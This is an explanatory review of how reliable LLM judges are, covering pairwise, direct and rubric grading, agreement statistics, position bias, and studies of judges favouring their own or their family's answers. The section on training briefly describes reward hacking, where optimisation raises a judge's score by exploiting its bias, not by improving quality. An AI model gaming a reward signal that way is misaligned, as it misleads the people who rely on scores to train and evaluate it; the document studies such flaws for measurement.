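# Reliability of LLM judges: self-preference, format sensitivity and small hand-labelled reference sets

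## What an LLM judge is and how its scores are checked

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades text written by language models, sometimes including its own. Developers use judges when an answer has no single correct form. A program can check a sum or run code, but it cannot assess whether a travel article reads well or whether medical advice leaves something out. People can, but they are slow and expensive, so judges have become the usual substitute. Whether judges' grades deserve as much trust as people's has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on how one measures agreement between the two.

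### Three ways of grading

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and is told to pick the better one. It returns a short explanation and a verdict, which can be the first answer, the second answer or a tie. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) give an example with a question about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-3.5 wrote one answer and the open model Vicuna-13B wrote the other, and both cover bowing, business cards, punctuality and gifts. GPT-4, the judge, picked the answer shown first and called it more detailed.

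Direct scoring gives the judge one answer at a time and asks for a number, often from 1 to 10. For one of the etiquette answers, a judge might return two sentences of reasons and an 8. Ranking twenty models takes only twenty direct scores per question, compared with 190 pairings, but direct scores distinguish less finely between answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on responses to 5,000 prompts. The の judges' scores changed from run to run and crowded near the top of the scale, so good and very good answers were hard to tell apart.

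In rubric grading, the judge receives an answer and a list of criteria, and returns a yes or no for each criterion. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), each criterion has a weight, which is positive for a merit and negative for a fault, and the score is the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets. A rubric for the etiquette question might give two points for bowing, two for handing over business cards with both hands and one for punctuality, and take off two for advising visitors to tip. One of the two answers earns all five points, and the other earns three because it says to treat the card with respect but doesn't mention using both hands.

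The same judge can give inconsistent results in direct scoring and pairwise comparison. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents cases where an answer gets the lower direct score but wins the pairwise comparison. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two OpenAI judges on 29 pairs of good answers. The direct scores within a pair differed on average by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges often named a winner in pairwise comparison.

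A judge given criteria in its prompt may not base its overall verdict on them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had judges give five criterion scores and an overall verdict in a single reply. The criterion scores accounted for about 74% of the variation in overall verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, but only about 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. Rubric grading avoids this problem because a program adds up the judge's yes-or-no answers, though each answer can still be wrong.

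### Leaderboards, training and safety tests

Leaderboards are the most visible use of LLM judges. Arena-Hard Auto, the leaderboard that Feuer and colleagues studied, gives each model 500 difficult user queries, has a judge compare the replies with those of a base model, and converts the verdicts into a ranking.

Judges also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where training adjusts a model so that its answers score higher. *Autorubric* (2026) describes one such run, which used 402 prompts, an average of 7.44 yes/no criteria per prompt and Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps. A judge's errors do more damage in training than on a leaderboard. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and training can raise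 the score by increasing the bias alone. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions under five different judges, and the resulting scores differed substantially.

In safety testing, a judge estimates how often a model breaks a policy or refuses a harmless request. Collot, Fraser and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, note in *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) that these estimates directly inform decisions about releasing a model.

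### MT-Bench and the argument from agreement

The standard argument for trusting LLM judges comes from MT-Bench, a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023. It consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater on 85% of first-turn votes, while two human raters agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong LLM judge matches human preferences about as well as people match one another.

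The 85% figure, however, covers only the 859 of 1,343 votes in which neither side called a tie. Agreement also ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so a benchmark with many unequal pairs will produce high agreement for any competent judge. Agreement between two individuals is also a low standard. A single rater agreed with the majority of human votes 90% of the time, which Zheng and colleagues treat as the upper limit for GPT-4.

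Human verdicts could change too. When people saw a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted their own, they were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases.

### From a confusion table to agreement figures

Checking a judge requires something to check it against. A gold label is the verdict that an evaluator takes as true for a given answer, and it may come from a person, a panel or a program that verifies the result. A hand-labelled set is a collection of outputs that people have graded for this purpose. Suppose such a set holds 100 answers, 80 good and 20 bad, and a judge passes or fails each one. Cross-tabulating the two sets of verdicts gives a confusion table:

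| Gold label | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Bad | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

Exact agreement is the share of answers on which the judge's label matches the gold label, which here is (76 + 10) / 100 = 0.86. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would reach 0.80.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the matches that chance would produce. The gold labels pass 80% of the answers and the judge passes 86%. Two raters who handed out verdicts at those rates without looking would both pass an answer with probability 0.80 × 0.86 = 0.688, and both fail it with probability 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.028. Chance agreement is therefore 0.716, and

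κ = (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716) = 0.51.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 76/80 = 0.95. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 10/20 = 0.50. Youden's J is their sum minus one, which gives 0.45 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (Some papers instead report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which gives the same information as J.) Only the specificity shows directly that this judge passes half of the bad answers.

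The figures also respond differently to the make-up of the set. Holding the judge's sensitivity and specificity constant and varying only the share of good answers gives:

| Share of good answers | Exact agreement | Kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 95% | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

Kappa can fall sharply in this way when one label dominates, so *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its deliberately imbalanced validation sets and instead reports raw agreement and two alternative coefficients.

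Collot and colleagues object to kappa on principle. If the gold label is the truth, they argue, a correction for luck is beside the point, and what matters is whether the judge preserves differences between models. Let x be the share of a model's answers that are good. The judge then passes a share

y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x),

and it follows that the measured gap between two models equals J times the true gap. With the judge above, two models with 80% and 60% good answers get pass rates of 86% and 77%, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 9.

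In one worked example, 83 of 1,000 answers violate a policy. The first judge catches 63 violations and wrongly flags 133 harmless answers, while the second catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. The second judge has higher exact agreement (0.90 versus 0.85), but the first has a higher Youden's J (0.61 versus 0.49), which is the share of violations caught minus the share of harmless answers wrongly flagged.

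The case for J is strong when the gold labels are correct and the judge errs at the same rates on both models. It is weaker when the gold label is one person's preference. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) defends chance correction with a simple example. If two raters each give a particular label to 95% of the items, they will agree on 90.5% of the items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

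All of these measures require gold labels, and statistics computed without them can mislead. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built short science answers from known components, so the correct verdict on each line of a ten-line checklist was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then graded the answers. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, it marked 10.4% of absent elements as present and 0.1% of present elements as absent. This gives a J of about 0.90, with nearly all the error on the lenient side.

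Zhu also computed KR-20, a coefficient from educational testing that needs no gold labels and measures how consistently the checklist lines rank the answers. It was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free verdicts. Because the two values are nearly equal, KR-20 here mainly reflects the set of answers, not the reliability of the judge.

### Repeat noise and position bias

Repeat noise is how often a judge changes its verdict when it gets the identical input again. Most of it arises because a language model draws each word at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, although small variations in how servers run the computation can still change the output. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on MT-Bench conversations. The most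 consistent, Qwen 3 at temperature 0.6, gave the same verdict on all three runs in 61.3% of cases. Yagubyan ran 50 trials per pair of answers at temperature 1, and on average 13.6% of trials differed from the majority verdict. That figure may also include the effect of answer order, which varied at random between trials.

Order matters because of position bias, a preference for the answer in a particular place, such as first. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the two etiquette answers, GPT-4 picked the other one, again on the ground that it was more detailed. In their tests on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so 23.8% of the time. The bias nearly disappears when the answers differ clearly in quality. GPT-4 was consistent in 98.8% of cases when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B.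 The conservative remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. Researchers measure the bias by how far the first position's share of wins, across both orders, is from 0.5.

### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it returns the same verdict again, and valid if the verdict is right. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured both for judges from nine providers. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks in March and April 2026, at temperature 0 and with built-in reasoning suppressed. (They also found little effect of answer length, and large shifts in the judges' rankings between benchmarks.)

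On MT-Bench, the judges' exact agreement with people ranged from 0.79 to 0.85 and their kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than its exact agreement, which Norman and colleagues attribute to chance agreement. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the two figures appear to cover different items. Exact agreement excludes ties. Norman and colleagues do not explicitly say whether kappa does too, but they describe the labels as A, B or tie and put the chance rate at about one third, which implies that kappa includes ties.

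Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa, has an exact agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. If both figures came from the same items, chance agreement would have to be 0.69. At a chance rate of one third, an agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77. At that same rate, the reported kappa implies an agreement of about 0.67 with ties included, close to the 66% that GPT-4 reached in 2023. On this estimate, about half of the gap between exact agreement and kappa comes from the handling of ties and half from chance correction. The average gap is only about 10 points on RewardBench, where every pair has one chosen and one rejected answer.

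A kappa near 0.5 on MT-Bench is not clearly bad, since Haldar and Hockenmaier found agreement of 0.478 among the human raters themselves on a subset of the benchmark. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters, so the comparison is only rough.

A judge can give consistent answers across repeated runs and still be biased or inaccurate. Norman and colleagues ran most of the judges several times on the same inputs and measured agreement across the runs with Krippendorff's alpha. Qwen 3 8B had the highest alpha on MT-Bench, 0.992, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.988, but their position biases were 0.192 and 0.125. A bias of 0.192 means that one position wins about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct answer, Qwen 3 8B had the third-lowest kappa of the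 21 judges, 0.289.

A judge can be expected to combine high repeat agreement with position bias, although the paper calls this a paradox. A judge that always chose the first answer would agree with itself perfectly, and high repeat agreement is easy to reach at temperature 0. It also occurs with low bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.977 for repeat agreement and changed its verdict on only 3.5% of pairs when the order of the answers changed.

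Averaging a judge's scores over many runs can make them more reliable without making them valid. In an audit of 11 essay-scoring judges, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) traced between 38% and 100% of the variation across repeated runs to the temperature setting. Each judge's severity, meaning how far its scores were above or below the human ones, hardly changed with temperature. Averaging therefore made a judge's scores more precise but did not remove its tendency to score higher or lower than humans. The best judge's error was smaller than the typical difference between two trained human raters on only one of four essay sets.

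## Self-preference as distinct from recognising a better answer

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants. Like a judge's severity, it does not average out over repeated runs. It is hard to measure because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be choosing the better ones. Researchers have responded with increasingly strict definitions, and the estimates have shrunk. Under the strictest definition with broad results, the average effect is about five percentage points, although a few large models show an effect of around twenty.

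### Raw win rate

The simplest measure of self-preference is the share of pairwise comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer over another model's. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, calculated this share for 11 open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 lines. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents on 500 mathematics problems (MATH-500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and a set of short programming tasks (MBPP+). Each judge saw every pair in both orders to limit position bias.

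Qwen2.5-72B, the largest judge, picked its own answer in 55% of the MATH-500 comparisons. This raw rate depends heavily on the opponent. It was 86% against Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, and only 16% against GPT-4o. A judge's rate can be high because it faces weak models, or low because both answers are usually right and it declares a tie.

The raw rate also rose with the judge's own accuracy on the task, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three benchmarks across the 11 judges. Judges that solved more problems were also better at telling which of two answers was correct (correlations of 0.71 to 0.90). A judge that is good at both solving problems and judging answers would therefore be expected to have a high raw rate.

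### Subtracting a gold label

The obvious correction is to bring in a gold label, which answer keys and code tests provide for these three benchmarks. Chen, Wei and colleagues looked only at questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, and calculated two figures:

- The legitimate self-preference ratio is the share of the judge's votes for itself in which its own answer was the correct one.
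- The harmful self-preference propensity is the share of the judge's wrong answers that it nevertheless preferred to a correct one.

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate ratio of 97% and a harmful propensity of 86%. Both figures can be high because the first is a share of the judge's votes for itself, while the second is a share of the questions it got wrong. Suppose a judge is right on 190 of 200 questions and wrong on 10, and votes for itself on 185 of the 190 and 8 of the 10. Then 96% of its votes for itself are legitimate, but it also votes for 80% of its wrong answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that strong models favour themselves mostly for good reason, but are especially prone to defend their own answers in the rare cases where they are wrong.

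The 86% is shaky, however. It is an unweighted average over seven opponents, and for five of them the figure is exactly 100%, which suggests that those figures are based on very few questions. Against GPT-4o, a stronger opponent, it is 53%. The two measures are also inconsistent in places. Against Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, Qwen2.5-72B scores 100% on both, which is impossible if both formulas use the same verdicts. The calculations may have treated ties differently. If so, the 86% is not quite comparable with the overall rate of 55%, although the paper compares them.

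For the many tasks with no answer key, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed the DBG score, which is the rate at which a judge prefers its own answers minus the rate at which "gold" judges prefer them. The gold judges were three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) deciding by majority vote, and a human study checked their verdicts. If a judge prefers its own answers 70% of the time and the panel prefers them 55% of the time, the score is 0.15.

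The panel members are all LLM judges, so any preference they share ends up in the gold label. Agreement between pairs of panel members was also moderate, with a kappa of 0.60 to 0.68. The derivation in *Beyond the Surface* also assumes that a judge's bias is only weakly related to the quality gap between the two answers. A breakdown of the score shows that this assumption fails for a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad.

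### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the difference between the judge's preference and the gold label into two parts:

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

Acc is the share of comparisons in which the gold label favours the judge's own answer. Illegitimate self-preference (ILSP) is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when the gold label favours the other one. Legitimate self-preference (LSP) is the same average when the gold label favours the judge's answer. Roytburg and colleagues read these probabilities from the model's output distribution instead of counting verdicts, so a comparison in which the judge gives its own answer a 60% probability contributes 0.6.

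Averaged over the two kinds of comparison, the judge's preference for itself is Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP. Subtracting Acc gives the expression above. Its first term is the share of comparisons in which the judge wrongly prefers its own answer, and its second is the share in which it wrongly prefers the other answer.

If a judge has Acc = 0.6, ILSP = 0.5 and LSP = 0.9, its unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and its unrecognised merit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Its bias is the difference, 0.14. The judge chooses its own answers 74% of the time, when they deserve to be chosen 60% of the time.

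For a judge that picks winners by coin flip, ILSP and LSP are both 0.5, and the formula reduces to 0.5 − Acc. The measured bias is then +0.30 for a model whose answers deserve to win 20% of the time and −0.30 for one whose answers deserve to win 80% of the time. Both figures are artefacts, because a coin flip doesn't depend on who wrote the answers.

The harmful self-preference propensity in effect measures only ILSP, which avoids the dependence on Acc but not the underlying problem. A judge that chose at random would still back half of its own wrong answers. The problem is worse than this example suggests, because ILSP counts only questions that the judge itself failed to answer well, where it is least likely to recognise a better answer.

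### Comparison with another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues therefore define self-preference as the excess probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior answer by another model. Their test works as follows:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer lost to an opponent's answer according to the gold label.
2. Find other models whose answers to the same question also lost to that opponent's answer.
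3. Have the judge compare each of these substitute answers with the opponent's answer, in both orders.
4. Subtract the average probability of a vote for the substitutes from the probability of a vote for the judge's own answer.
5. Average the differences over all such questions and use a paired t-test to check whether the mean is above zero.

In the worked example, the judge backed its own wrong answers 50% of the time. If it also backed other models' wrong answers to the same questions 44% of the time, only 6 of those 50 percentage points could be due to the answers being its own. In the formula, 0.176 of the 0.20 in unearned credit would arise whoever wrote the answers, leaving 0.024 as possible self-preference.

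The change of definition can reverse the ranking of judges. Six Qwen2.5 models of different sizes compared their answers to AlpacaEval, a set of general user requests, with those of Llama-3.1-70B:

| Judge | Backs its own losing answer | Excess over substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 3.3 points |
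| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The two smallest models are the most biased if judged by ILSP alone, but they appear to be choosing almost at random, and they pick other models' losing answers about as often as their own. The 32B model picks its own losing answers least often, but it has the largest excess over its rate for other models' losing answers.

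### Results by dataset

Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to four earlier studies, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. One study is by Chen, Wei and colleagues, and another is by Chen, Wang and colleagues. In the third, a 2024 study of news summaries, Panickssery and colleagues linked self-preference to models' ability to recognise their own text. The fourth, by Mahbub and Feng, used reading-comprehension questions and examined whether rewording an answer to disguise its author reduces the bias.

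Of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset, 28 still show a statistically significant excess. The averages below weight each judge equally:

| Dataset | Judges | Backs its own losing answer | Excess over substitutes | Judges with a significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 11 | 39% | 2.0 points | 2 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 11 | 33% | 4.4 points | 7 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 11 | 49% | 6.9 points | 7 |
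| AlpacaEval (user requests) | 8 | 38% | 6.6 points | 5 |
| WMT19 (translation) | 3 | 32% | 4.8 points | 3 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 3 | 35% | 11.0 points | 3 |
| QuALITY (reading) | 3 | 33% | −2.5 points | 1 |
| CNN/DailyMail (summaries) | 2 | 48% | −20.0 points | 0 |
| XSum (summaries) | 2 | 49% | −21.3 points | 0 |

On MATH-500 the effect nearly disappears, and seven of the 11 judges have an excess at or below zero. (The text of the paper gives five, but its results table shows seven.) But the samples are small, with 20 to 144 losing answers per judge. Qwen2.5-7B has an excess of 9.4 points on 29 answers and just misses significance, at p = 0.051. The mathematics results are weak evidence that any particular judge is free of self-preference.

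The signal on MMLU is more robust. Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the excess grows steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model, and Llama-3.3-70B has the largest, at 23.3. Roytburg and colleagues find this surprising for a multiple-choice test. They suggest that training may have led models to prefer a particular style of persuasion, which affects their verdicts, but they did not test this.

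Chance alone would produce about two or three significant results in 54 tests at the 5% level. Twenty of the 28 significant results have p-values below 0.001, so chance cannot account for most of them.

Roytburg and colleagues also compared the judges' uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the vote, which is highest when a judge is split 50–50. Judges that were uncertain about their own losing answers were about equally uncertain about the substitutes (a correlation of 0.85). This fits the view that hard questions, rather than authorship, produce most of the unearned credit. But it is not strong evidence against self-preference, because entropy doesn't depend on which answer the judge favours. A judge that gives its own answer 60% of the vote and a substitute in its place 40% has the same entropy in both cases, despite the 20-point excess.

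### What the 89.6% figure measures

Descriptions of the most quotable figure from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 89.6%, conflict. According to the body of the paper, evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. The abstract instead links the figure to the "total self-preference probability mass" in a sentence about the findings that remain significant, which suggests nearly the opposite. The lay summary on the conference page describes it as the share of reported instances that lack the signature of true self-preference.

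The paper's results support the wording in the body. For each combination of judge and dataset, one can divide the rate at which the judge backs the substitutes by the rate at which it backs its own losing answers. This ratio is 44/50, or 88%, in the worked example and averages 89.6% over the 50 combinations outside the two news-summary datasets. The figure is therefore an average ratio between two voting rates, not a count of findings, judges or individual verdicts.

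The ratio also varies a good deal between combinations. In 17 of the 50, it is 100% or more, meaning that the judge backed other models' losing answers at least as often as its own. In the average, these cases offset others in which the judge clearly favoured itself. Capping the ratio at 100% lowers the mean to about 85%. Among the 28 combinations with a significant excess, the mean is about 75%. Across all 50 combinations, judges back their own losing answers 39% of the time on average, 4.8 percentage points more than they back substitutes.

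### How well the substitutes match

The test is only as reliable as the match in quality between the judge's answer and the substitutes. They all lost to the same opponent, but some may be much worse than others. A strong model's wrong answer may contain nine correct steps and one slip, while a weak model's may make no sense from the start. A fair judge would choose the strong model's answer more often, and if the judge is that strong model, the difference will look like self-preference. This could explain part of why the excess grows with model size.

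It could also work in the other direction. On the news summaries, the substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and GPT-4 favoured their losing summaries about 20 percentage points more often than its own. Better losing summaries from the newer models seem a more likely explanation than a GPT-4 bias against its own summaries.

Roytburg and colleagues report that a judge's win rate correlates well with that of its substitutes (0.85), which suggests that the two are similar in ability overall. They also reran the analysis on MATH-500, MBPP+ and MMLU with only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy as substitutes. For the three judges with the largest excess in this comparison, the numbers fell:

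| Judge | All substitutes | Two closest in accuracy | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 points | 7.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 points | 3.9 points | 11.8 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 points | 2.1 points | 13.5 points |

With the closer match, only Qwen2.5-72B's excess is more than two standard errors above zero. Roytburg and colleagues regard the results as consistent with their main analysis, and they may be, given the larger standard errors. But the drop would also be expected if weaker substitutes had inflated the excess.

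The last column controls for the judge's mistakes about the final answer. A judge that wrongly gets 12 as the answer to a problem will tend to favour any solution that arrives at 12, including its own. This is a mathematical error that does not depend on who wrote the solution. Roytburg and colleagues therefore used only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning and wording differed. The excess remained clear for all three judges, at more than three standard errors. Sharing a wrong final answer therefore does not explain the excess, although it could still arise if the judge's own wrong answers were better argued.

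These checks are suggestive at best, because the appendix that reports them is not fully consistent with the main results. For example, Gemma-2-27B's excess averages −6.8 points in the appendix but +3.6 in the main table on the same three benchmarks.

### Substitutes from the judge's own family

A substitute can also come from the judge's own developer. If Qwen2.5-7B favours text from all Qwen models, using an answer by Qwen2.5-14B as the baseline subtracts that preference from the measurement. Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answers 50% of the time, those of other models in its family 50% and those of unrelated models 40%. If half of the substitutes come from its family, the baseline is 45% and the measured excess is 5 percentage points, although the judge favours its own family by 10.

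Roytburg and colleagues tested for this by excluding all substitutes that came from the judge's own provider. The mean excess rose from 2.0 to 2.3 points. A hidden family effect would produce a rise, but this one is very small. The size of the family effect it could reflect depends on how many of the substitutes came from the judge's provider. If a quarter did, a rise of 0.3 points would correspond to an average family advantage of 1.2 points.

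The check is more reassuring about the average than about individual judges, since averaging over many judges could hide a strong family effect in one line of models. It also does not separate self-preference from family preference, because the excess includes both when relatives are excluded. Chen, Wei and colleagues leave the question of family preference to future work.

### Whether reasoning reduces the bias

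The choice of definition also matters for remedies. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. On MATH-500, the harmful self-preference propensity of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 57% to 19%, and that of Qwen2.5-32B from 71% to 56%. Versions trained for long reasoning scored lower still (17% and 35%), although these are different models and get different questions wrong.

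A fall of this kind can mean only that reasoning made the judge more accurate. Testing whether reasoning reduces self-preference itself requires looking at the excess over substitutes. Roytburg and colleagues measured this excess for five judges on three benchmarks and describe the results as inconsistent. Their tables are somewhat more favourable. The excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of the 15 cases, including all five on MMLU, although the text mentions a rise there. For Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, it fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points. On MATH-500, however, the excess for Qwen2.5-14B rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points. The number of losing answers also differs greatly between the two conditions (28 and 122 in that last case), so they do not cover the same questions.

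### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach is to look for pairs of answers of equal quality, rather than only equally bad ones. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 20 models, most of them newer than those in the studies above. The models answered 100 AlpacaEval questions, and two benchmark judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers count as equal if their average scores differ by at most 0.25.

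Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs that included its own answer. It saw every pair in both orders, and a vote for itself counted only if it picked its own answer both times. For the baseline, the model judged equal pairs written by other models, with one answer in each pair designated as the target. The bias is the rate at which the model picked its own answer both times minus the rate at which it picked the target both times.

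LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest bias. It picked its own answer in 74% of equal pairs, against a baseline of 43%, a difference of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, with 19% against 42%, a difference of −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models and three had a bias close to zero.

Some of these scores mean little because the judge could not reliably recognise a better answer. Yang and colleagues also gave each judge 100 pairs with a large quality gap, and seven of the 20 judges picked the better answer less than 80% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the three judges with a score near zero, got 51% right. Its baseline of 0.007 implies that it almost never picked the same answer after the order was swapped, so its lack of self-preference comes from position bias. Of the 13 judges that reached 80%,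 six had a bias above 0.08, four had one below −0.08 and three were in between.

The breakdown by task type is unusable because its figures are inconsistent. Qwen3-235B-Thinking has an overall bias of 0.124, but the text lists a bias between 0.336 and 0.540 on each of the three task types that make up 86% of the questions, and a separate table lists different values.

The larger problem is that the baseline corrects only for position bias, not for general tastes such as a liking for long answers. Yang and colleagues argue that it cancels out these tastes because they also affect the judge's verdicts on other models' answers. But their definition counts every pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer as the target once. If the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, exactly one of these two entries counts as a success. The baseline is therefore always half the rate at which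 the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whatever its tastes.

Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer and also writes the longest ones. Its baseline is 0.5 and it picks its own answer every time, so its bias score is 0.5 even though it ignores authorship. More generally, if all 20 judges had identical tastes and no self-preference, models with popular styles would have positive scores, models with unpopular styles would have negative ones, and the average would be about zero. The actual average is 0.017. Shared taste could therefore produce much of the spread between LongCat and Claude, so the results give little support for calling either model biased for or against itself.

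A smaller concern is whether the pairs are equal in quality. Three experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of similar quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. That agreement is decent, since Yang and colleagues deliberately chose close cases, but some of the "equal" pairs may still differ in quality.

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in four models where it was high. The judge chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decided the verdict. This lowered the bias by 31.5% on average and by 70% for LongCat. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes raised it slightly. Because the baseline is weak, part of the reduction may come from judges giving less weight to general style, which would still be useful.

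Finally, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot separate a judge's preference for its own answers from a preference for answers by related models. They say they excluded the two benchmark judges' model families from the test to avoid family bias, but the 20 models include two Gemma 3 models, which come from Google, as does Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Gemini scores Gemma's answers too high, Gemma's answer is actually worse in some of the pairs counted as equal.

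## How much judges favour their own model family

Family preference is a judge's tendency to overrate answers from other models in its developer's line, as Claude Opus would if it overrated an answer from Claude Sonnet. It can distort a leaderboard even when no judge grades its own answers. In three studies that compared several judges on the same answers, the average effect was between one and seven percentage points. Individual judges vary much more, and some underrate answers from their own family.

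### Comparing judges on the same answers

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts, giving six pairs of answers per prompt. One judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, making 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. An answer scores 1 if it wins in both orders, 0 if it loses in both and 0.5 if the two verdicts contradict each other. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gives that family's answers. The two scores in each pair add up to 1, so a judge's support for the four families adds up to 2.

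A simple measure of family preference is a judge's support for its own family minus its average support for the other three. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a support of 0.620 and the other families' answers 0.460 on average, a difference of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others 0.501 on average, a difference of −0.004. By this measure, the Qwen judge strongly favours its own family and the Yi judge does not.

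But the whole panel also rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest. The alternative is to compare different judges' scores for the same candidate. Qwen's own judge gave its answers an average of 0.620, which is 0.076 above the other three judges' average of 0.544. Yi's judge gave Yi's answers 0.497, also 0.076 above the other three judges' average of 0.421, so the two judges favour their own families equally.

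| Family | Support from its own judge | Own judge's support for other families | Other judges' support for this family | Difference within the judge | Difference between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

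The algebra shows where the first measure goes wrong. Let judge j's support for candidate family c be

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c),

where b is the candidate's general strength and γ is the extra support from this particular judge. For family f, the difference within the judge works out at 4/3 × (b(f) + γ(f, f)), while the difference between judges is 4/3 × γ(f, f). Strength adds 0.084 to Qwen's figure in the first measure and takes 0.080 off Yi's. Across the four families, the first measure has a correlation of 0.95 with candidate strength, and the second has one of −0.24.

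The strengths cancel out in the average over all four families, so both measures give the same overall lift of 6.7 percentage points. The error affects only the figures for individual families.

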